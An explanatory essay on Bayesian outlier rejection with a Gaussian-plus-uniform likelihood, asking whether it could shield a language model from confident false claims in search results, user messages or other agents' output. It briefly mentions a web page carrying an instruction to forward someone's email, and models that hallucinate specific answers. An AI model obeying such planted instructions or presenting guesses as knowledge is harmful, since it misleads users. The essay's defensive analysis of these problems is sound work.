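# Discounting unreliable sources with a Gaussian-plus-uniform likelihood, and whether it would protect an AI system from confident errors

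## The problem of confident sources that know nothing

Bayesian statistics treats beliefs as probabilities and gives rules for how evidence should change them. One of its oldest practical problems is how to handle a source that confidently reports a number but turns out to have known nothing about it. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly encounter such sources because their answers depend partly on their training and partly on text supplied with the question.

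Suppose a model is asked how high a certain dam is. The dam appeared a few times in its training data, and without looking it up the model would answer "about 120 metres", give or take 10 or 20. A search then returns a web page that puts the height at 180 metres, with no qualification or source. The page's writer may have copied the figure from the entry for a different dam, or another language model may have written the page and made the number up. The same figure could also come directly from a second model working on the same task, again with no qualification or source.

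A reasoner who simply believes the page will repeat its errors, but ignoring every page would make searching pointless. The Gaussian-plus-uniform likelihood is a rule for how far to move an estimate toward what a source reports. It corrects a particular fault in the textbook way of combining measurements, and the dam example is enough to show that fault.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The *prior* is what the reasoner believes about the quantity before hearing the report. It is a distribution, with a probability for every height the dam might have. Suppose it is a bell curve (a Gaussian, or normal, distribution) that peaks at 120 metres and has a spread (standard deviation) of 10 metres. About two thirds of the probability then lies between 110 and 130 metres, and about 95% between 100 and 140.

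The *likelihood* gives, for each height the dam might really have, the probability that the page would report the figure it does. Calculating it requires a theory of how pages go wrong. The usual theory is *Gaussian error*, in which the reported figure equals the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative, and more likely to be small than large. These errors have their own spread, σ. If σ is also 10 metres, the page will be wrong by more than 20 metres about one time in twenty, and by more than 60 metres about once in 500 million.

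Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each value, then rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, the reasoner's belief after taking the report into account. If the figure on the page had been 130 metres, the posterior would be another bell curve, peaking at 125 with a spread of about 7 metres. The peak falls midway because the prior and the page are equally precise. This seems right, because two rough sources that roughly agree should leave the reasoner a little surer than either would alone.

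When the two are not equally precise, the peak is their average, with each weighted by one over the square of its spread. Press (1996), in *Understanding Data Better with Bayesian and Global Statistical Methods*, calls this the "freshman lab" answer. Press, an astrophysicist, was thinking of the published measurements of how fast the universe expands, which disagreed by far more than their claimed errors could explain.

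### The Gaussian compromise

In units of 10 metres, counted from 120, the prior is N(0,1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1. The error spread is 1, and the actual report is 6. The posterior is therefore centred at 3, or 150 metres, a height that the prior makes very improbable and the page contradicts.

Worse, the spread of the posterior is still about 7 metres, the same as when the page agreed. In an all-Gaussian model, the width of the posterior depends on the two spreads, not on whether the sources conflict. So the reasoner is more confident after the contradiction than before it, and gives a chance of about one in 90,000 that the dam is 120 metres high or less, and the same chance that it is 180 metres or more.

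This happens because the tails of a Gaussian fall off so quickly. If the dam is really 120 metres high, the page's figure is off by six standard deviations, which is almost impossible under Gaussian error. If it is 180, the prior is off by six. At 150 each is off by three, and two errors of three standard deviations are about 8,000 times as probable as one error of six. The model does not allow for the explanation most human readers would think of, that one of the two figures is wrong.

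O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review about fifty years of work on conflicts of this kind. They call the compromise "not a realistic resolution" when the posterior conflicts with the sources that went into it. Sivia makes the same point in *Dealing with Duff Data*, where the traditional estimate from two discordant measurements lands halfway between them and implies that both are highly unlikely. Sivia also fitted a straight line to simulated data containing a few rogue values. The true slope was 10, but the ordinary method returned −1.5, with a stated error of only 0.8.

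The standard check for such cases is a chi-squared test. It divides each measurement's difference from the average by that measurement's standard deviation, squares the results, and compares their sum with the number of measurements minus one. For the dam, the sum is 9 + 9 = 18, when a value near 1 would be normal. Press says that an average that fails this test has no justification at all. But the test shows only that something is wrong, and the reasoner still has to decide what to believe about the dam.

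Under the plain Gaussian model, a single report can move the estimate by any amount. The course text *Bayesian methods to deal with outliers* shows this by differentiating the likelihood. With equal spreads, every extra metre in the page's figure moves the estimate by half a metre, however implausible the figure. A typing error that turned the height into 1,200 metres would move the estimate to 660 metres.

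The other is that a source sets its own weight in the average through its *stated precision*, meaning how small an error it claims or appears to have. If the page's figure of 180 metres came with a claimed error of 1 metre instead of 10, the posterior would move to 179.4, and the prior would hardly count. Press describes a "maverick" scientist who can pull the average as close as desired to a favourite value, whatever the opposing evidence, by publishing unrealistically small error bars, and who faces no penalty for doing so.

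### Allowing for a source that is just wrong

The reasoner can fix this by assuming that the report is either the truth plus Gaussian error (the *informative component*) or a number drawn uniformly from a wide range, regardless of the truth (the *noise component*). Before reading the report, the reasoner sets the probability that it is noise, called the *noise probability*, ε. A report of 180 metres could now be noise, and this explanation becomes more probable the further the figure lies from what the reasoner already believed.

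People reason this way without any formula. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) gives everyday examples. A low price is attractive until it becomes suspiciously low. In an online experiment comparing two versions of a product, an improvement of 2% with an error of 1% is persuasive, but an improvement of 50% with the same error is not, because it suggests that somebody set the experiment up wrongly.

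Cunningham credits the statistician Bruno de Finetti with an early example of this idea in 1961, and Sivia traces the "good-and-bad data" model, in which a measurement is either sound or faulty, to George Box and George Tiao in 1968. In Sivia's version and in Press's, a bad measurement still scatters around the true value, but much more widely than a good one. The uniform version instead assumes that a bad report carries no information about the true value, which seems to be a better description of a height copied from the entry for another dam.

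### Having no idea, and not mentioning it

A source that answers "I have no idea" does no harm, because it gives no number and leaves the prior unchanged. The plain Gaussian model also copes fairly well with a source that admits its figure is vague. Suppose the page had put the dam at 180 metres but warned that the figure could easily be off by 100. Using 100 metres as the error spread moves the estimate from 120 to about 120.6 metres, which is roughly the right shift for such a vague source.

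The difficulty is a source that sounds confident but knows nothing about the matter. Its report is *"no idea" testimony*, meaning that it carries no information about the matter. This depends on where the number came from, whether or not it is right. If the page's writer had guessed 125 metres at random, the figure might be close to the truth, but it would still be "no idea" testimony. Lying is different, because a liar may know the true height and choose a false one for its effect.

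Language models often produce such testimony. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Each answer on its own looks like precise knowledge, because naming a day implies an error of less than a day. Only the disagreement among the three answers shows that the model was guessing, and someone who receives a single answer doesn't see it.

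Kalai and colleagues attribute the habit of guessing to the way developers grade models. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits ignorance, just as a student does better by bluffing in an exam. They add that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found in *Wrong with Confidence* that readers cannot tell from a model's wording that it is guessing.

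### How outside claims reach a language model

A claim about the dam can enter a model's input by several routes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source: OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the assistant, or a tool. When the model calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, the application appends the tool's response as a new message and then runs the model again on the longer list. *Retrieval*, which means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input for use in its answer, often works this way.

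Users supply claims too, either by asserting something ("I read that it's 180 metres") or by pasting in a document. The user role can also carry other data, since OpenAI describes it as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Developers may also insert messages under the assistant's role that the model never produced, so a figure that looks like the model's earlier answer may come from somewhere else.

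An AI system's sources can also include other models. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, three agents (copies of a model, each with its own task) examine the same software change for correctness, security and missing tests, with the instruction to "reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings". In another OpenAI example, two agents each read the notes for a different software release, and a coordinating model combines their findings. These two agents' material does not overlap, so if one makes something up, the other's findings can't be used to check it.

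Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) classes tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs", and treats whatever a subordinate agent returns to its coordinating model the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI are both mostly concerned here with commands. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority, so the model doesn't have to obey an instruction on a web page to forward somebody's email. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in such material as information.

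That settles whether the model should obey the page, but not whether the dam is 180 metres high. A sentence with no authority as an instruction can still be excellent evidence, and a user who is entitled to direct the model can misremember a figure. Anthropic asks the model to use good judgment about evidence and to trust a well-established programming tool more than a low-quality website. OpenAI has revised its text since 2025, and according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update of August 18, 2026 clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

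Whatever its route, the claim reaches the model as text. Software converts that text into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes, and "180 metres" yields the same tokens whether it comes from a national survey or a writer who guessed. The surrounding words and the name of the site may hint at the difference, but the formula requires values for σ and ε, and web pages seldom give either.

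### Two senses in which the rule could "govern" a model

The proposal that a mixture likelihood might govern how a language model weighs claims is ambiguous, and the two readings call for different evidence.

On one reading, the model's behaviour follows the formula although nobody designed it to. One could test this by asking a model many numeric questions without any document, then asking them again with a false figure in the input, and measuring how far the answer moves as the false figure gets further from the original answer. Under plain Gaussian weighting, the answer would move in proportion to that distance. Under the mixture, it would move towards figures that are slightly off, then by less and less as the distance grew, and for wild figures it would end up about where it started. A match would be evidence only about the model's behaviour, because quite different computations could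 produce the same curve, and the next version of the model might not show it.

On the other reading, people build or train a system to apply the formula. A separate program could extract the number from each page, assign the page an ε, compute the posterior and pass the result to the model. Or developers could train the model itself by rewarding answers close to the posterior. Anthropic draws a general distinction between guiding a model with clear rules and decision procedures, and cultivating judgment that it can apply in context. The separate program is a decision procedure. Training falls between the two, since the developers have a formula but the model may learn only a rough habit of distrust.

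The separate program does the arithmetic reliably, but its inputs are uncertain because someone has to choose ε. If they set it to zero for a page that looks respectable, the system reverts to the plain Gaussian model and will put the dam at 150 metres. A model that uses no formula might disregard the same page. An experiment in which an ordinary model rejects absurd figures is therefore no evidence that a purpose-built system would work. Testing that requires running the system and the unaided model on the same false pages and comparing their errors.

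## What the mixture does to a single claim

Under the plain Gaussian model, a page that put the dam at 180 metres moved the estimate from 120 metres to 150. Suppose the reasoner now allows a 10% chance that the figure is noise, which could fall anywhere from 0 to 1,000 metres. With everything else unchanged, the estimate moves only to 120.9 metres.

### Deriving the posterior

Write θ for the true value and x for the figure in the report. The prior is a Gaussian with mean m and spread τ. If the report is informative, x equals θ plus a Gaussian error of spread σ. If it is noise, which has probability ε, then x is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width W, so its probability density is 1/W throughout that range. The likelihood adds the two possibilities:

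(1 − ε) · N(x; θ, σ²) + ε/W

Here N(x; a, b) is the height at x of a bell curve with mean a and variance b (the square of its spread).

Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the prior, N(θ; m, τ²). Since the likelihood is a sum of two terms, the product is too. The noise term, ε/W, doesn't depend on θ, so it multiplies the prior by a constant without changing its shape.

The informative term multiplies two bell curves, which means adding their exponents. Apart from a factor of −½, those exponents can be rearranged as follows:

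(θ − m)²/τ² + (x − θ)²/σ² = (θ − [m + k(x − m)])²/(kσ²) + (x − m)²/(τ² + σ²)

with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²). The first term on the right is a bell curve for θ, and it is exactly the compromise that the plain Gaussian model produces, centred a fraction k of the way from the prior mean to the report. The second term doesn't contain θ at all. It measures how surprising the report is. Together with the constants it becomes N(x; m, τ² + σ²), the density that the reasoner would have given to the figure x before reading it, if sure that the source was informative. The variances add because the report can differ from m for two reasons: the prior mean may be off, and so may the source.

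Rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior:

w · N(θ; m + k(x − m), kσ²) + (1 − w) · N(θ; m, τ²)

w = (1 − ε) · N(x; m, τ² + σ²) / [(1 − ε) · N(x; m, τ² + σ²) + ε/W]

So the posterior is a mixture of the ordinary Gaussian posterior and the unchanged prior. The *trust weight* w is the probability that the report was informative, judged after reading it. The posterior mean moves from m by w · k · (x − m), which is the ordinary Gaussian shift multiplied by w.

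The trust weight is easier to follow as the odds that a report is informative, which start at (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 to 1 when ε is 0.1. The reported figure x multiplies these odds by W · N(x; m, τ² + σ²), its density under an informative source divided by its density under a noisy one. The odds rise if x is near the prior mean and fall if it is far away.

Wallace's 1980s paper *On the identification of outliers in a simple model* uses the same likelihood for a case in which a faulty observation "cannot be expected to have any resemblance" to a true one. Wallace also explains why it is better to keep w as a weight than to sort observations into good and bad. A hard cut-off discards the most extreme good observations and keeps the bad ones that land near the middle. This makes good observations look more tightly bunched than they are, and collecting more data does not fix it.

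### A worked example

Keep the prior for the dam at 120 metres with a spread of 10, but let the page look more precise, with an error spread of 5 metres. In units of 10 metres, counted from 120, this means m = 0, τ = 1 and σ = 0.5. With ε = 0.1 and W = 100, the fraction k is 0.8, and the results for six possible reports are these:

| Report | Distance from prior (units of 10 m) | Trust weight w | Shift, plain Gaussian | Shift, mixture | Posterior spread, mixture |
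|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m | 1 | 0.995 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 140 m | 2 | 0.985 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| 150 m | 3 | 0.898 | 2.40 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| 160 m | 4 | 0.348 | 3.20 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| 170 m | 5 | 0.014 | 4.00 | 0.06 | 1.10 |
| 180 m | 6 | 0.0002 | 4.80 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

For reports up to about 140 metres, the mixture behaves almost exactly like the plain Gaussian model. Between 150 and 170 metres, the estimate moves back towards its prior value, and at 170 it is within a metre of that value. This return to the prior as the report gets more extreme is called *outlier rejection*.

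In the row for 160 metres, an informative source would produce the reported figure with a density of about 0.0006 per unit, while a noisy source would produce it with a density of 0.01, about 17 times as high. The odds therefore fall from 9 to 1 in favour of the report to about 9 to 17, which is a trust weight of 0.35.

The largest shift is about 2.17 units, or nearly 22 metres, and it comes from a report of 151 metres, about 3.1 units out. Setting the derivative of the shift to zero shows that the shift peaks when the probability that the report is noise, 1 − w, equals (τ² + σ²)/(x − m)². Here both are about 13%, so the shift is largest while the reasoner still thinks the report is probably sound.

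So if the dam really is 120 metres high, a page that gives 151 does far more harm than one that gives 180 or 500. The mixture protects well against absurd figures, which are easy to catch anyway, but less well against an error of 31 metres, which is easy to miss.

The mixture can also give too much weight to a lucky guess. If a writer who knew nothing put down 125 metres, reading it would raise the trust weight from 0.9 to 0.997 and shrink the reasoner's spread from 10 metres to about 4.5. The estimate would move by only 4 metres, but the reasoner would be about twice as sure, even though the guess carried no information.

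### Two peaks and a misleading average

For a claim of 160 metres, the posterior has two peaks, with a deep trough between them at around 140 metres. The peak at 120 metres comes from the prior and holds 65% of the probability. The peak at 152 metres is the Gaussian compromise between the prior and the claim. It holds 35% of the probability but is narrower, so the two peaks are about equally high.

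The mean of this distribution is 131 metres, which matches neither of the two likely heights. The true height has about a 25% chance of being within 5 metres of 120 and about a 26% chance of being within 5 metres of 152, but only a 14% chance of being within 5 metres of the mean. A system that reports only 131 leaves out the useful part of its answer, which is that the height is probably near either 120 or 152 metres and that one more source should settle which.

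The mean has the smallest expected squared error, so it is the best answer when losses grow with the square of the mistake, even if the distribution has separate peaks. If the answer only needs to be roughly right, and all large mistakes are equally bad, it is better to pick one of the peaks.

At a report of 160 metres, the posterior spread rises to 17.5 metres, well above the prior's 10 metres, so the contradiction leaves the reasoner less certain than before. Under the plain Gaussian model, the spread would be 4.5 metres for any report, which would give no sign of the conflict.

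### Changing the inputs

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The middle columns give the distance at which the reasoner considers the report equally likely to be noise or not, and the largest shift that any single report can cause. The last column gives the distance of the report that causes that shift. All distances are in units of 10 metres.

| Setting | Distance where w = ½ | Largest shift | Caused by a report at |
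|---|---|---|---|
| Base case (ε = 0.1, σ = 0.5, τ = 1, W = 100) | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| ε = 0.01 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| W = 1,000 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| σ = 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| σ = 1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| τ = 2 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| τ = 20 | 48 | 28 | 39 |

**The noise probability.** Raising ε fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.5, only reduces the half-trust distance from 4.5 to 3.0. The distance depends on the square root of a logarithm of ε, so even a bad guess at ε changes it little. But the choice of ε has a large effect on a report that falls between those two distances. The 160-metre report moves the estimate by 27 metres if ε is 0.01 and by less than 2 metres if it is 0.5.

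A single report gives the reasoner little evidence for checking ε, and a larger set of observations gives a bit more. *Bayesian analysis of outlier problems using the Gibbs sampler* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 1991) illustrates this with Charles Darwin's data on 15 differences in height between cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants. Two of the differences, −67 and −48, are suspiciously low. With ε fixed at 0.05, the lowest value had a probability of almost 0.40 of being an outlier, and the next slightly over 0.20. When Verdinelli and Wasserman treated ε as unknown, with an average of 0.05, the probability for the lowest value dropped a little, but the estimate of the typical difference hardly changed.

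The range of the noise, W, matters almost entirely through the ratio ε/W, so making the range ten times wider has nearly the same effect as making noise ten times rarer. If the reasoner capped the range at 300 metres, roughly the height of the tallest dams, the half-trust distance would fall from 3.8 to 3.4.

The edges of the noise range are more dangerous than its width. If the range stops at 1,000 metres, the uniform component gives zero probability to the mistyped height of 1,200 metres. The Gaussian component gives it a tiny but nonzero probability, so the formula sets w to exactly 1, which treats the report as fully reliable and moves the estimate to 984 metres. Whoever sets W must therefore make the range cover every figure that a source could print, including impossible ones.

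One fix is to give the noise a small constant density along the whole number line. This is not a probability distribution, since its total is infinite, but the formula for w still works. *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures* studies a related problem, fitting several bell curves to data that contain gross errors, and shows that the constant density resists those errors better than a uniform component stretched over the range of the data.

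The mixture reduces the advantage a source gains by claiming a tiny error. If the page's claimed error spread falls from 5 metres to 1, a report of 150 metres moves the estimate by 23.9 metres instead of 21.5, but a report of 160 moves it by only 4.5 instead of 11.1. The smaller claimed error cannot account for the larger gap, so the mixture treats the source as more likely to be unreliable.

The plain Gaussian model almost entirely accepted the figure from Press's maverick, 180 metres with a claimed error of 1 metre. Under the mixture, the same figure moves the estimate by less than a millimetre. But a cleverer maverick would claim the same precision for 148 metres and move the estimate by 24 metres, more than a modest source could with any figure.

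**The spread of the prior** matters more than any other input. In the opening example, the model's own answer was about 120 metres, "give or take 10 or 20". If the prior spread is 10 metres, a report of 170 moves the estimate only to 120.6. If the spread is 20, the same report has a trust weight of 0.90 and moves the estimate to 162.

A very vague prior gives almost no protection. Suppose the quantity can be negative, so that a wide bell curve makes sense, with τ = 20 and a noise range of 100 units centred on the prior mean. A claim 5 units from the mean has a trust weight of 0.95 and moves the estimate by 4.7 units. The trust weight doesn't fall to 0.5 until the claim is 48 units away, and the noise range ends at 50. The only evidence of noise the formula uses is how surprising a claim is, and a reasoner who expects almost any figure will find few surprising.

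The mixture therefore protects a system against false claims about facts it already knows fairly well, where it least needs outside help. It offers little protection on obscure facts, which are the usual reason for looking something up. For those, the system has to rely on ε, which it must set using something other than the claimed figure.

### When the surprising claim is true

Rejection makes the estimate less accurate when the prior is wrong. Suppose the dam is 170 metres high and a competent survey reports 170. The mixture leaves the estimate at 120.6, almost 50 metres too low, while the plain Gaussian model would give 160. The mixture cannot distinguish an accurate surprising claim from a baseless one, because the two pages contain the same number.

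How often an informative report is distrusted depends on whether the reasoner's stated uncertainty is accurate. If the true heights of such dams scatter around the model's guesses with a spread of 10 metres, about one informative report in 1,500 gets a trust weight below one half, while the reasoner rejects 92% of the noise. If all the inputs are right, no other rule has a smaller average squared error.

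Now suppose the model is overconfident, and its guesses scatter by 20 metres while the formula still uses 10. The share of good reports with a trust weight below one half rises to about one in fifteen. Losing these reports does the most harm, because they would have corrected the model's largest mistakes.

A reasoner can hedge against this by giving the prior heavier tails, so that it treats being badly wrong as unlikely but not absurd. A common choice is Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but falls off much more slowly, at a rate set by its degrees of freedom. With a t prior of three degrees of freedom and the same 10-metre scale, the trust weight for the 170-metre report rises from 0.014 to about 0.8, and the half-trust distance grows from 38 metres to a little over 70. The reasoner now takes the survey into account, but it gives the same weight to any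 page with an invented figure of 170, because no setting can separate the two using the number alone.

Robust methods are usually somewhat less accurate when the data are clean. A simulation in *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors* (2026) began with 120 clean observations, where the Gaussian fit had an error of 0.38 and a heavy-tailed fit had an error of about 0.47. As one entry was moved out to 30 standard deviations, the Gaussian fit's error rose to 0.66, while the heavy-tailed fit's error stayed near 0.47. The heavy-tailed method isn't the Gaussian-plus-uniform mixture, and the loss of accuracy on clean data will differ from problem to problem.

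### Where the idea comes from

De Finetti pointed out in *The Bayesian Approach to the Rejection of Outliers* (1961) that rejecting outliers needs no special rule. In the example Cunningham cites from the paper, a Bayesian who believes that errors have heavy tails discounts outliers just by applying Bayes' rule. John Tukey had introduced the wider-Gaussian model of bad observations in 1960, and Box and Tiao analyzed it with Bayesian methods in 1968.

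In 1973, Philip Dawid worked out when an outlier is rejected completely, so that the posterior ends up as if the outlier had never arrived. In 1979, Anthony O'Hagan gave conditions that are easier to check. Both deal with a location parameter, a quantity that sets where the reports are centred, such as the height of the dam.

The condition compares how fast two tails fall off. The prior's tail describes how unlikely the reasoner thinks it is that the truth lies far from 120 metres, and the error distribution's tail describes how unlikely the source is to make a large error. As the gap between prior and report grows, the posterior settles near whichever has the lighter tail, because a large miss on the other side is more probable. It therefore stays near the prior only if large errors become rare more slowly than large deviations of the truth from 120 metres.

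The condition can also work against the prior. A reasoner who has a heavy-tailed prior but treats the source's errors as strictly Gaussian will abandon the prior and believe the report, however extreme. If both tails are heavy in the same way, neither may dominate, and the posterior can keep two peaks. O'Hagan and Pericchi therefore describe the less favoured source as wholly or partially rejected. In Cunningham's example, a 50% improvement in a product experiment is suspicious because real effects of product changes have fairly heavy tails, but mistakes in setting up an experiment have heavier ones.

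The shape of the noise determines how quickly the report loses influence. For t-distributed errors with ν degrees of freedom, *Bayesian methods to deal with outliers* derives the pull of an observation at distance r from the fitted value as (ν + 1)r/(νσ² + r²). This rises at first, then falls roughly in proportion to 1/r. With the Gaussian-plus-uniform mixture, the pull falls much faster because the trust weight shrinks with the Gaussian density, which falls exponentially in the square of the distance.

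With the worked example's prior and 5-metre error scale, four models of the source give these shifts in metres for the dam. The t model has three degrees of freedom. The wider Gaussian is 20 times as wide as the good one and has a probability of 0.1.

| Report | Plain Gaussian | Student's t | Wider Gaussian (Box and Tiao) | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 m | 40 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 220 m | 80 | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
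| 920 m | 640 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 0 |

The wider Gaussian treats even a bad observation as a poor measurement of the right quantity, so the observation keeps a small pull on the estimate that grows with distance. That is reasonable for a faulty instrument, but the uniform component is better for testimony from a source that has no idea of the answer, provided the report falls within the uniform's range.

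In many practical problems, using a heavy-tailed model matters more than which one you use. *Bayesian methods to deal with outliers* fits a straight line to 20 points, including several outliers. The Gaussian fit has a slope of 0.25, while two heavy-tailed fits with different assumptions about how the error bars might be wrong both have slopes of about 0.45.

O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the theory's results do not reach models as complicated as those statisticians routinely use. Later work has narrowed some of the gaps. For example, *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (Pia and Vanhatalo, 2026) covers a family of models for counts. But according to *Outlier-Robust Bayesian Multivariate Analysis with Correlation-Intact Sandwich Mixture* (2025), typical heavy-tailed models for several related quantities at once do not completely reject outliers, and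 it takes a specially built distribution to do so.

### The mixture in current use

Engineers have used the uniform version for years where a wrong reading could be anything. In *Robust Factorization Methods Using a Gaussian/Uniform Mixture Model* (2020), a program tracks points across several images, and a mistracked point may lie anywhere in the picture, so the uniform density is one over the picture's area. *Probabilistic Dense Reconstruction from a Moving Camera* (2019) applies the model to depth estimates, where good ones scatter around the true depth and bad ones are spread evenly between the nearest and furthest depths of interest. In both cases the hardware or the scene fixes W, but nothing comparable fixes it for web pages.

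*Automated Outlier-Robust Bayesian Profile Fitting for Magnetically Confined Plasmas* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses Box and Tiao's wider Gaussian to fit temperature and density profiles for KSTAR, a South Korean fusion device. Measuring channels can fail in ways that their stated errors do not reflect, for instance when stray laser light gets in. Researchers usually remove such readings by hand, which is impractical when a season of experiments leaves thousands of moments to analyse. The default settings give each reading a probability of 0.003 of being bad, and make the error spread for bad readings 20 times the stated one. These settings imply that a reading becomes more likely bad than good once it lies about 4.2 stated errors from the fitted curve.

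Kim and colleagues keep the probability that each channel is an outlier and store it with the fitted profile as a quality indicator. A program that weighed web pages could do the same with the trust weight. A user who saw "131 metres" next to a trust weight of 0.35 would at least know to check the figure.

The plasma fits also need more computation than the dam. With one report, the posterior has two parts, and the formula gives both exactly. Each further report doubles the number of parts, since it too may be informative or noise. Twenty reports make about a million parts, so statisticians approximate. Verdinelli and Wasserman used Gibbs sampling, which alternates between guessing which observations are bad and estimating the quantity on that assumption. *Gibbs Sampling Will Fail in Outlier Problems* (1996) shows that the procedure can get stuck around one peak when outliers hide one another,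 and can then give wrong probabilities that particular observations are bad.

The method in *Expectation Propagation for approximate Bayesian inference* (2013) replaces each observation's contribution with a bell curve and adjusts these curves until they settle. Its standard test case, the "clutter problem", is to find a signal among readings that may be unrelated to it. The method scales well, but its final answer is one bell curve. For the dam and the 160-metre report, that would be a broad curve peaking at 131 metres, a height that is less likely under the exact posterior than either 120 or 152.

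## Claims in words, and how to set the chance that a source is noise

Most claims a language model reads are not measurements. A page might state that the French engineer André Coyne designed the dam. A bell curve cannot describe errors in such a claim, because a wrong name is not numerically close to or far from the right one. The mixture still works if the reasoner replaces the range of heights with a list of possible answers.

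### A witness who may be guessing

Suppose the list has N answers. An informative source gives the true answer with probability q, its accuracy, and otherwise gives a wrong one. A noise source picks from the whole list regardless of the truth. If both kinds of source spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong answers, then from a single report the reasoner can't tell which kind of mistake was made, so it may as well set q to 1 and count every mistake as noise. With two answers, a source that is right 90% of the time behaves like one that gives the true answer 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two at random.

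Bovens and Hartmann make this simplification for laboratory equipment in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They assume that an instrument either reports the truth every time or is "no better than a randomizer". Their 2003 book, *Bayesian Epistemology*, treats witnesses the same way.

Let h be the prior probability that the claim is true, and let a be the probability that a guessing source would make this particular claim. The reasoner can hear the claim in two ways. Either the source knows and the claim is true, which has probability h(1 − ε), or the source is guessing and happens to land on it, which has probability εa. The trust weight is the first of these divided by their sum:

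w = h(1 − ε) / [h(1 − ε) + εa]

The claim is certainly true if the source knew, and as probable as it was before if the source guessed, so its posterior probability is w + (1 − w)h.

Suppose a second model answers "yes" to the question of whether Coyne designed the dam. There are two possible answers, so a is ½, and ε is 0.2. The result depends on what the reasoner believed beforehand:

| Prior probability of the claim | Trust weight w | Posterior probability |
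|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.88 | 99% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20% | 0.62 | 69% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.07 | 8% |

The trust weight starts at 0.8 and falls whenever h is less than a. In the 5% row, the reasoner concludes that the source was probably guessing, yet gives the claim six times the probability it had before. Both changes are correct. A "yes" multiplies the odds on the claim by nine in every row, but a claim that started out very unlikely is still unlikely afterward.

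People seem to reason in a similar way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in a source after it makes an unlikely claim, and their results support Bovens and Hartmann's model. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) cites further evidence, from *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), that lay people judge a claim and its source together, at least in simple scenarios.

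Improbability alone doesn't lower trust, because the odds that a source is informative are multiplied by the ratio h/a. If a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery of 10,000 tickets, the prior probability of that number, h, is one in 10,000. The probability that a newspaper printing a number at random would print that one, a, is also one in 10,000, so the ratio is 1 and the trust weight doesn't change. In the numeric mixture, a corresponds to the density of the noise, 1/W.

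### What a guessing source would have said

For heights, the ruler supplied the list of alternatives. Words have no ruler, and the choice of list can change the answer completely.

The reasoner who gives Coyne a 5% chance raises it to 32% on hearing "Coyne designed it" if the two possible answers are "Coyne" and "not Coyne". If the list instead names 100 engineers and a guessing source is equally likely to pick any of them, a falls to 0.01 and the same claim raises the probability to 95%, even though the prior and the noise probability are unchanged.

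Which list is right depends on how the system got the claim. A model that guessed evenly among the possible answers would be right half the time on "Did Coyne design it?" but would hardly ever name Coyne in answer to "Who designed it?" A system that consults a second model should therefore ask open questions that don't suggest the answer. A web page is harder to handle because it wasn't written in answer to the system's question, and there is no obvious list of the statements it might have contained instead. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, raises the same difficulty about Bayesian treatments of experts. To apply Bayes' rule in full, a listener needs a prior probability for every report that any expert might make on any subject, including subjects the listener has never heard of.

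Even with an agreed list, the reasoner has to know how the speaker chooses from it. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, gives an old puzzle as an example. A prison will execute one of three inmates, Art, Bob or Carl, with equal probability. The guard knows which one but may not tell Art his own fate, so Art asks for the name of someone who will go free, and the guard says "Carl". If Art is the one to die, the guard could have named either Bob or Carl. If the guard would have chosen between them by tossing a coin, Art's chance of execution is still one third. If the guard always says "Carl" when the rules allow it, the chance is one half, and if the guard always prefers to say "Bob", it is zero. Shafer points out that if Art has no evidence about the guard's habits, he cannot make a good Bayesian argument.

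The uniform distribution is a poor guess about those habits when the source produces fluent text. A model that lacks the name of the dam's designer will produce a plausible name instead of picking evenly from a list of engineers. Suppose a guessing source gives each answer with the same probability that the reasoner assigns to it. Then a equals h for every claim, the ratio h/a is always 1, and the trust weight stays at 1 − ε, so even a very surprising claim wouldn't count against its source. The probability of the Coyne claim would rise from 5% to 81%. This is a serious problem for outlier rejection in words, because a model that makes up a claim and a model that evaluates it may have learned from much the same text, and so assign similar probabilities to the same claims.

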